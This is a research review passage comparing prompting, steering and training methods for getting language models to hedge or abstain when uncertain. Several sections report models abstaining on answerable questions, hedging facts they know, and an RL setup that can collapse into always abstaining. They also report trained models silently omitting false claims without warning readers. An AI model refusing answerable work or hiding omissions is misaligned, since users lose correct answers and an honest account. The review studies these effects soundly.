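Adding "Unknown" to a prompt's list of allowed answers lets a model express doubt, but it can also change the results a great deal, as Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*. They gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 1,000 logic problems from two collections, FLD and FOLIO. Each problem has a set of statements and a conclusion that the model must judge true or false. All the problems had a definite answer.

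Adding "Unknown" as an answer option lowered average accuracy by 19.8 percentage points, from about 79% to 59%, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time. The effect was largest for GPT-5.4-nano on FLD, where accuracy fell from 61.9% to 23.2%. On four sets of multiple-choice questions, covering science, medicine, general knowledge and logic, the models chose "Unknown" at most 7.4% of the time and accuracy hardly changed. Layout didn't explain the difference, because the logic problems gave similar results when the researchers labeled the options A, B and C.

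The researchers then replaced "Unknown" with a random word, either "Triangular" or "Cerulean". The models chose these words almost as often as "Unknown", with rates that differed by at most 6.2 points. In one response, the model wrote that it could not determine the answer and would use "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty".

Ling and colleagues argue that the extra option triggers the abstention and that models may have learned to imitate the surface pattern of abstaining. In support, they removed the option and reran the problems on which the models had abstained, and the models got about 66% right. When they asked the models to explain their abstentions, at least 94.6% of the explanations described the problem as unanswerable by anyone, rather than beyond the model's own abilities.

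The results show that a model can sometimes answer a problem it abstained on, but they don't show that the model had no doubt about the answer. On a true-or-false problem, a guess is right half the time. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, it gets *k* + (1 − *k*)/2 right, which equals 66% when *k* is 32%. The models may therefore have known the answers to only about a third of the problems they had declined.

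The option also cut the error rate from about 21% to 6%, assuming all the remaining replies were either true or false. The models gave up a quarter of their correct answers and 71% of their wrong ones, which is much better than random. They lost about 1.35 correct answers for each error removed, so the option was worthwhile if an error does more than 1.35 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. The result looks so bad because the accuracy score doesn't count avoided errors.

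The random words fit this reading too. FLD and FOLIO also contain problems whose correct label is "Unknown", and a third verdict is natural when the task is to decide whether a conclusion follows. A model given the options "True", "False" and "Cerulean" can infer what the third is for. The response about a placeholder suggests this, though it is only one response.

In some abstentions, the model seems to have found the correct answer but not reported it. The researchers used a separate classifier to identify the conclusion in the models' written reasoning. It classified the reasoning as reaching the correct answer in 40.6% of the abstentions and as pointing to a wrong label in another 37.4%.

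How often a model abstains depends on both its uncertainty and the answer options it is given. A developer who adds an "Unknown" option should also run the same questions without it, to see how many correct answers are lost when the option is available. The abstention rates of two prompts are weak evidence of which one made the model better at recognizing its limits.

### Drafting and revising

Self-Refine, which has the model draft an answer and then rewrite it, made Llama hedge too much in its short answers on UNCLE. It seems better suited to long answers, because the model can consider each claim after writing the whole text. Yang and colleagues tested it alongside the other prompts in LoGU.

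| Questions | Model | FA, instruction | FA, Self-Refine | Errors, no request | Errors, instruction | Errors, Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Mistral | 43.6 | 38.3 | 27.9 | 22.3 | 27.2 |
| | Llama | 53.8 | 51.8 | 20.4 | 14.9 | 18.8 |
| LongFact | Mistral | 88.5 | 86.2 | 4.55 | 1.85 | 4.61 |
| | Llama | 89.3 | 85.0 | 7.45 | 2.67 | 6.38 |
| WildHallu | Mistral | 75.4 | 72.4 | 8.31 | 5.20 | 8.29 |
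| | Llama | 78.7 | 77.0 | 6.24 | 3.29 | 5.13 |

Self-Refine had lower FA and more errors than the plain instruction in all six comparisons. UA was higher in two of them, both for Mistral, and lower in the other four. For example, UA for Llama's WildHallu answers fell from 45.8% to 28.7%.

Mistral's revised answers had almost the same number of errors as its answers with no request for uncertainty, which suggests that it changed little in the second pass. By the formula used earlier, Llama's revised LongFact answers kept about 36 correct claims, more than the 22 under the instruction but fewer than the 44 with no request. They still lost 7.3 correct claims for each error removed, more than the 5.9 that random deletion would have lost.

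In UNCLE, Llama's EA with Self-Refine works out to about 46% on short questions, ten points lower than with the instruction alone. In paragraphs, it is about 50%, slightly lower than with the instruction.

LoGU's revision prompt may have added to the problem, because its example deletes a birth date instead of hedging it. A clearer example might help, but the draft-and-revise strategy did little better on other models in MetaFaith's tests. It raised faithfulness for Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, lowered it for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and left Llama-3.1-70B unchanged. A second pass gives the model no new evidence, so if it couldn't tell which claims were doubtful while writing them, it may be no better at spotting them when rereading.

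### Do hedging words keep their meaning?

All these prompts let the model choose its words, and faithfulness scores are based on how a human reader would interpret them. But a model might consistently use "perhaps" for claims it is fairly sure of, and a reader could then learn what the word means when that model uses it. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for this kind of consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 question sets.

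They told the models to use at most one hedging phrase per sentence when uncertain. They again measured a model's confidence in a sentence by how well other sampled answers agreed with it, then averaged the confidence over all sentences containing the same phrase. If a model writes "I think" in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the phrase has a value of 0.7 for that model and set of questions. They treated the absence of a hedge as another phrase, with its own value.

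A phrase's value predicted the model's confidence fairly well on new questions from the same set, with an average error of 0.08–0.16. On different sets, the error rose to 0.12–0.29, and for GPT-5 it more than doubled, from 0.11 to 0.26. So a value for "probably" worked out from GPT-5's answers to trivia questions could be far off on science questions.

The ranking of the phrases at first seemed more stable. For most models, the order from least to most confident was similar across question sets, with a rank correlation of 0.68 or more. But much of this came from the unhedged sentences, as the results without them show for five of the models:

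| Model | Error, same questions | Error, other questions | Rank correlation | Rank correlation, hedged sentences only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

All of these models except Qwen3-1.7B were much more consistent about whether to hedge than about which hedge to use. Different phrases also had similar values, although the models' confidence in individual sentences usually ranged from 0 to 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest error on other questions, at 0.12, but its phrases differed very little in value, so their stability isn't much use to a reader.

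A prompt that asks for finely graded hedges will therefore probably produce more varied hedges but not much more information. The same result also gives some support to the yes-or-no counting of hedges in LoGU and UNCLE.

Another option is to choose the hedging phrases for the model. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimate the confidence that an answer conveys and correct that estimate using questions with known answers. Their software then looks up hedging phrases that convey the corrected confidence, and a language model rewrites the answer with them. This method loses the main attraction of a prompt because it needs labeled data and several extra steps, but the strength of the hedge no longer depends on the model's habits.

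## Why do prompted hedges miss what the model does not know, and does training do better?

Most of the prompts compared so far changed how often a model hedged much more than they improved its choice of what to hedge. Studies of models' internal activity suggest that the tendency to sound doubtful is partly separate from the model's actual uncertainty, so a prompt could make a model sound more doubtful without making use of that uncertainty. Training may connect the two better because it can show a model its own mistakes.

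### A direction for doubt

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of thousands of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, looked for a direction in this space that corresponds to doubtful wording. They asked models short factual questions with a prompt that encouraged uncertainty, and had a larger model rate how doubtful each answer sounded. They then averaged the points for the questions with the most doubtful answers and subtracted the average for those with the least doubtful.

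Adding the resulting direction to a model's activations made the wording of its answers more doubtful, and subtracting it made the wording more assertive. A direction calculated from one set of questions also worked on two other sets.

The researchers measured actual uncertainty with semantic entropy. They sampled several answers to each question, grouped the answers that meant the same thing, and calculated the entropy over the groups. If doubtful wording reflected actual uncertainty, it would increase with semantic entropy, but the correlation between the two averaged only 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.28 for Mistral-7B and 0.32 for Qwen2.5-7B. It was 0.60 for the much larger Llama-3.1-70B.

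Semantic entropy somewhat understates the connection. A model that always replies "I don't know" sounds very doubtful, but its answers all mean the same thing, so its semantic entropy is low. This probably helped lower Llama-3.1-8B's correlation to 0.05 on PopQA, where it refused 43% of the questions. It explains less of Mistral's low correlation of 0.24 on Natural Questions, where refusals made up only 6% of the answers.

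Ji and colleagues then used the direction to correct the models' wording. When their software predicted that an answer would be wrong, it pushed the model toward expressing doubt, and pushed harder the more the semantic entropy exceeded the doubt expressed. The table shows percentages before and after this correction, averaged over three sets of questions.

| Model | Confident errors | Correct answers | Refusals |
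|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.4 → 22.3 | 48.5 → 46.4 | 19.1 → 27.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 46.9 → 29.1 | 45.3 → 43.4 | 7.8 → 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 → 34.6 | 35.7 → 34.9 | 16.2 → 22.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 29.7 → 23.5 | 64.1 → 62.9 | 6.1 → 10.1 |

A correct answer still counts as correct in this table if the model hedges it, so comparing only the answers that were lost altogether is fairer. Llama-3.1-8B lost 2.1 correct answers and 6.7 wrong ones per 100 questions, or 0.31 correct answers for each wrong one. Refusing at random would have lost 1.5 correct answers for each wrong one.

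Semantic entropy determined which questions to correct, and the direction only supplied the doubtful wording. Even a random push on the same questions reduced Llama-3.1-8B's confident errors on PopQA from 33.7% to 28.8%, compared with 21.6% for the real direction. A prompt that pushed every question along this direction would make a model hedge more, but no better at choosing when to hedge. Ji and colleagues didn't compare prompts, though, so the claim that hedged exemplars work this way is an inference.

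### Features and circuits that decide whether to answer

Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, used short logic stories to look for smaller parts of the mechanism in Qwen3-4B. In one story, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, and the story rules out the white box. If asked whether the pencil is in the blue box, the model should say that it might be. If the story also rules out the red box, the model should say that it is.

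The researchers used a transcoder, which breaks a layer's computation into many features that are easier to interpret. They found that certainty was the default, supported by a broad set of features active in both kinds of story. Uncertainty depended on a small set of features that had to override this default. Suppressing 20 of these features cut the share of correctly uncertain answers from 99% to 0%, while suppressing the top 20 certainty features had no effect on answers given with certainty.

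Strengthening the 20 uncertainty features corrected 32 of the 34 stories where the model had wrongly used confident wording. It also corrected 30 of 82 errors when the model could say "I don't know", but only 1 of 241 when it had to give a confidence score from 1 to 5. The same features therefore affect hedging and abstention but have little effect on numerical scores.

The researchers strengthened the features only on stories the model had got wrong, so this experiment doesn't show whether the features help the model express doubt in the right places. A separate test suggests they could also cause needless doubt. When the researchers strengthened them on questions about everyday events, some answers about probable events became less certain too, though the shift was larger for improbable ones.

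*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error by testing ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights on answerable and unanswerable questions. Before a model writes anything, it scores every possible first word. The researchers took the highest score for any word that would not begin an abstention and subtracted the highest score for a word that would. In about 98% of cases, the difference correctly predicted whether the model would answer or abstain.

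The difference was also generally larger for answerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.81. Still, the models leaned toward answering about 30% of the unanswerable questions and toward abstaining on 32% of the answerable ones. Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to a circuit that typically included about 5% of a model's components. The components that favor abstaining tend to act in later layers than those that favor answering, and are often too weak to reverse the decision.

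Strengthening the abstention components reduced wrongful answers from 29.6% to 19.7% but raised wrongful abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. The models abstained more often, with almost no net gain in accuracy. Strengthening the components that favor answering had the opposite effect, and again the models made about as many new errors as they avoided.

A small classifier using the circuit's activity raised the share of correct decisions from 69.2% to 81.4% and cut wrongful abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. If half of the questions were answerable, as the other figures suggest, wrongful answers also fell, to about 25%. The same kind of classifier, using randomly chosen components instead, was right only about 69% of the time. The circuit therefore held information about which questions were unanswerable, and the models didn't fully use it.

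This is the clearest support for the view that a model's willingness to express doubt is separate from its ability to doubt the right answers, but the evidence about prompts is indirect because Nguyen and colleagues didn't compare prompts that ask for hedges. Their questions also either had no definite answer or lacked the necessary evidence, so the circuit may not be as good at detecting that a model has misremembered a fact such as a birth date.

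### Training on the model's own errors

LoGU trains the model on examples that show where its own knowledge fails. Yang and colleagues first have the model answer ordinary questions. GPT-4o splits each answer into claims and checks them, as in LoGU's scoring, then rewrites the false ones as hedges. For example, "She was born on August 15, 1974" becomes "I am not sure when she was born." GPT-4o then joins the claims back into fluent text. In the first stage of training, the model learns to imitate about 38,000 of these revised answers.

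The second stage uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a model's weights to make a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected answer to the same question. For each question, the revised answer ranks above the original, which ranks above a deliberately bad version that hedges true claims and states false ones as fact. These three answers form three pairs, so the model learns to avoid both invented facts and needless hedges. The paired exemplars in LoGU and UNCLE addressed only invented facts.

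The revised answers also demonstrate omission, because Yang and colleagues aim for hedges to make up 20% of the claims. With a target share of α, the number of false claims to rewrite is

$$\min\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\times\text{true claims},\ \text{false claims}\right)$$

This gives 3 hedges for the invented engineer's biography, which has 12 true claims and 8 false ones. As the paper describes it, the revised answer contains only the true claims and these 3 hedges, so it leaves out the other 5 false claims. Mistral's average biography, with 17.7 true claims and 27.9 false ones, would have about 4 hedges and 23 omissions.

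### What the trained models gained and lost

After both training stages, Llama's FA on biographies was 71.4%, with 4.84 errors per answer, compared with 60.6% and 9.86 errors for its best prompt, paired exemplars. Mistral's FA was 65.4%, compared with 43.6% for the instruction. In all six combinations of model and question set, the trained model had higher FA and UA than any prompt.

The next table shows correct claims and errors per answer, first with no request for uncertainty and then after training. The number of correct claims lost per error removed and Llama's correct claims are calculated from the published scores, as before.

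| Model and questions | Correct claims | Errors | Price of training | Lowest price among the three prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, biographies | 17.7 → 12.3 | 27.9 → 6.54 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Mistral, LongFact | 28.4 → 21.8 | 4.55 → 2.09 | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| Mistral, WildHallu | 20.8 → 18.9 | 8.31 → 3.49 | 0.39 | 1.6 |
| Llama, biographies | 22.0 → 12.1 | 20.4 → 4.84 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Llama, LongFact | 43.9 → 25.4 | 7.45 → 2.36 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
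| Llama, WildHallu | 18.1 → 16.5 | 6.24 → 2.68 | 0.47 | 1.5 |

On LongFact and WildHallu, training lost fewer correct claims per error removed than any of the three prompts did. On biographies its ratio was no lower, but it removed about three-quarters of the errors, while the prompts removed between 7% and 52%. Two prompts left slightly fewer errors than training did: the instruction on Mistral's LongFact answers and paired exemplars on Llama's WildHallu answers. But they also left fewer correct claims, 14.2 instead of 21.8 for Mistral and 12.2 instead of 16.5 for Llama.

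Much of the improvement on biographies came from leaving claims out. The biographies Mistral wrote after training had 21.4 fewer errors and 5.4 fewer correct claims than the originals, but only 6.3 hedges. At least 20 claims per biography therefore disappeared without a warning to the reader. The average answer also shrank from 401 to 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

For Llama, imitating hedged answers in the first training stage did no better than putting hedged exemplars in the prompt. FA on biographies was 58.5% after the first stage and 58.7% with the exemplars, and FA after the first stage was also slightly lower on the other two sets of questions. The preference stage then raised FA on biographies to 71.4%. Imitation helped Mistral more, with FA on biographies reaching 54.5% after the first stage, compared with 41.7% with hedged exemplars.

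Preference training without the first stage gave even higher FA on biographies, at 68.7% for Mistral and 74.8% for Llama. But UA was lower than after both stages, and Yang and colleagues report that the models didn't express uncertainty effectively, so high FA alone would have been a poor reason to choose this version.

The training questions came from the same three collections as the test questions, which may have favored the trained models. ASQA is a better test because it was not used in training. On ASQA, training reduced Mistral's errors from 4.00 to 1.56 per answer, slightly below the 1.73 it made with the instruction. Its correct claims fell from 9.9 to about 8.4 with training and to 4.8 with the instruction. The trained Llama made slightly more errors than Llama with the instruction, 2.02 compared with 1.73, but kept about 13.9 correct claims instead of 6.6. Training therefore avoided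 most of the loss of correct content on unfamiliar questions too.

A model's uncertainty can also guide hedges without training. Yang and colleagues calculated semantic entropy for each claim in Mistral's answers and had GPT-4 rewrite the most uncertain tenth as hedges. On biographies, UA was 83.1%, against 80.7% for the trained model, but the trained model scored higher on the other two sets of questions. FA was only 41.7%, but rewriting a tenth of the claims could have raised it to about 43% at most. The method also needs repeated sampling for every answer.

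Training does not take much compute for models of this size. The two stages took under four hours on eight Nvidia A100 GPUs for each model, not including the use of GPT-4o to prepare the training data. But a developer who can access a model only through a company's service may not be able to use this method.

### Training for short and long answers

For UNCLE, Yang and colleagues trained three versions of each model in the same two stages. Short-DPO learned from short questions, Long-DPO from long ones, and Mix-DPO from a mixture with 70% long questions. The table compares their results on short questions with those from hedged exemplars. The odds ratios are calculated from the published scores, and random hedging would give a ratio of 1.

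| Model | Method | UUR | KCR | EA | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Hedged exemplars | 86.2 | 23.4 | 47.6 | 2.0 |
| | Short-DPO | 38.6 | 79.5 | 63.7 | 3.7 |
| | Mix-DPO | 38.1 | 79.4 | 63.5 | 3.6 |
| | Long-DPO | 71.3 | 61.0 | 65.0 | 4.3 |
| Mistral | Hedged exemplars | 58.1 | 67.5 | 63.6 | 2.9 |
| | Short-DPO | 45.8 | 77.0 | 64.1 | 2.8 |
| | Mix-DPO | 28.1 | 81.9 | 59.5 | 2.0 |
| | Long-DPO | 58.1 | 62.7 | 60.8 | 2.3 |

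Training clearly made Llama better at hedging what it did not know without also hedging what it knew. Long-DPO hedged 71.3% of the facts the model did not know and still stated 61.0% of those it knew, whereas with hedged exemplars the model stated only 23.4% of the facts it knew. Relative to the instruction, Long-DPO lost about 0.9 correct answers for each error it removed, and hedged exemplars lost 1.56.

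Training isn't necessarily better than a prompt, even when both aim at the same behavior. For Mistral, ten exemplars in the prompt worked about as well as the best training, with an EA of 63.6% compared with 64.1% for Short-DPO and nearly the same odds ratio. Long-DPO hedged the same share of unknown facts as the exemplars but stated fewer of the known ones, so the prompt was better than Long-DPO by both measures.

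The results for paragraphs are less favorable to training. Llama trained with Long-DPO hedged 40.7% of the facts it did not know, up from 12.5% with hedged exemplars, but KCR fell from 75.8% to 57.6%. The odds ratios were close, at 3.3 and 3.1, so training mostly made Llama hedge more often, with little change in how well its hedges targeted the facts it did not know. Mistral's odds ratio did rise, from 1.5 with hedged exemplars to 2.7 with Long-DPO.

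Llama's FA in paragraphs also fell from 58.0% with the instruction to 51.5% with Long-DPO. Omission is a likely cause, because UNCLE counts a missing fact as incorrect and the LoGU method trains models on answers that leave out false claims. The share of known facts that Llama stated incorrectly or omitted rose from about 17% to 25%, but the published scores don't separate errors from omissions, so they can't confirm that omission caused the drop.

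Training on one answer format only partly taught the models to hedge in the other. Short-DPO hedged few unknown facts in paragraphs (13.4% for Llama and 10.8% for Mistral), while Long-DPO hedged most unknown facts in short answers. As the share of long questions in the training data rose from 10% to 90%, Mistral's EA on short questions fell by 7.8 points, while its EA in paragraphs rose and then fell.

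Yang and colleagues also report that Llama's Short-DPO hedged 40.1% of facts in both formats. This conflicts with their main results, which imply that it hedged only about 11% of facts in paragraphs. Their figures on agreement between the formats are therefore poor evidence that training made hedging consistent.

### What the hedges say

A prompted model may hedge without identifying the missing fact. In LoGU's biographies, the instruction often produced broad hedges such as "I have no detailed information about Annabel's early life." The trained models more often named the detail, as in "I am not sure when Annabel was born." After both training stages, 26% of Mistral's justified hedges and 39% of Llama's were about dates, while few were about personal life in general.

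A specific hedge tells the reader what to look up. It can also replace a date that the model might otherwise invent, while after a vague hedge about someone's early life, the model can still invent the date in the next sentence. UA doesn't measure this advantage because LoGU excludes vague hedges from the score. The instruction's UA of 76.6% on Mistral's biographies therefore covers only its more specific hedges.

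The trained models' hedges are specific largely because of how the researchers made the training answers. Each hedge in those answers replaces a single claim, and the rewriting instruction includes suggested phrases such as "I am not sure when". Exemplars with equally specific hedges might have a similar effect, but the comparison of hedge topics covers only the zero-shot instruction and the two stages of training.

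Specific hedges can still be confusing. A trained model's answer about Aegon the Conqueror, a king in George R. R. Martin's novels, includes his year of birth, followed by "I am not sure when exactly this event occurred." It also includes the statement that the identity of his parents "remains uncertain". A reader could take this to mean that the novels leave the question open, when in fact the model lacks the information.

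### How people rated the answers

Three computer science graduates rated Mistral's answers to 100 questions for helpfulness and fluency on scales from 1 to 5. They compared the original answers, answers prompted with the instruction, and answers from models trained with hedge targets of 20% and 60%. They found the 20% version the most helpful and rated the 60% version lower on both scales. The 20% version was only slightly less fluent than the original answers. The raters agreed well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.759, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

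But the raters saw the answers with every claim marked as correct, incorrect or uncertain. Under their guidelines, answers with a large share of correct claims and few incorrect ones were also supposed to get high scores. On critical points, uncertainty was generally to be considered better than an error. The helpfulness ratings therefore partly repeat what FA measures. They don't show whether ordinary readers, who can't see which claims are false, would find the hedged answers more useful. The fluency ratings are better evidence that too many hedges make an answer unpleasant to read.

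### Learned abstention in 2026

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compares a prompt with two learning methods, using Qwen3-14B on short factual questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The prompt stated a confidence threshold and included two examples. The researchers also used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights according to the rewards its answers receive.

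The other method leaves the model that writes the answers unchanged. A separately trained copy, called a selector, uses the question and the proposed answer to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. Software shows the answer only if this probability is above the threshold. The researchers trained the selector on 8,000 of the model's answers, which they had labeled right or wrong. They also tested a simpler filter based on the original model's estimate of whether its answer was true.

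The scores use the rule from Kalai and colleagues, rescaled so that with a threshold of *t*, a correct answer earns 1 − *t* points and an error loses *t* points. The table averages the results for thresholds of 65% and 85%, at which an error loses about 1.9 and 5.7 times as many points as a correct answer earns. The reinforcement learning row gives the best of four variants.

| Method | TriviaQA answered | TriviaQA errors among answers | TriviaQA score | Natural Questions answered | Natural Questions errors among answers | Natural Questions score |
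|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Confidence filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |

On 1,000 TriviaQA questions, the prompt would give about 453 correct answers and 341 wrong ones, while the selector would give about 264 correct and 45 wrong. The selector is the better choice when the harm from an error is more than about 0.64 times the benefit of a correct answer. Compared with the confidence filter, the selector gave over 100 more correct answers with almost the same number of errors. Both methods chose from the same proposed answers, so the improvement came from better selection.

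The advantage of reinforcement learning over the prompt is less certain. Terven and colleagues didn't plan that comparison in advance and give no margin of error for it. Their planned comparisons between variants of reinforcement learning were inconclusive because the results changed direction between training runs. When the stated threshold was raised from 65% to 85%, the share of TriviaQA questions that the best variant answered fell by only 2 points, so even a trained model responded weakly to the threshold.

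On Natural Questions, no method scored above zero, the score a model would get by always abstaining. The selector was trained only on TriviaQA, so its estimates may not have suited the new questions. The grading was also strict, and the software had marked 40 of the 150 responses chosen for review wrong when they were right. Correcting these grades barely changed the selector's advantage on TriviaQA and didn't establish a positive score on Natural Questions.

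Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, explain one reason reinforcement learning can be unreliable. The obvious reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an error and something in between for abstaining. But if the model starts to abstain on nearly every problem, it rarely tries an answer that could earn more, so it gets almost no signal to change its behavior. In their tests, standard methods could produce a model that always abstained.

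Their method, GracefulRL, instead maximizes

$$(1-c)\log p_{\text{correct}} + c\log(1-p_{\text{error}})$$

Here *c* sets how much the model should avoid errors. The first term falls steeply as correct answers become rare, so the model still has a strong incentive to answer. During training, each problem comes with an instruction that matches the value of *c*, from "always attempt an answer" to "Be quite careful and avoid guessing," so the model can learn what each level of caution means in practice instead of interpreting the words on its own.

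On AIME competition mathematics problems, the most cautious setting reduced errors from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the share of correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. It lost about 0.04 correct answers per error removed, far fewer than abstaining at random would. Arora and colleagues compared GracefulRL with other training methods, not with a prompt given to an untrained model. The result may also depend on the subject. A model can often notice while working that a calculation isn't leading to a solution, but recalling the wrong birth date involves no steps that could reveal the mistake.
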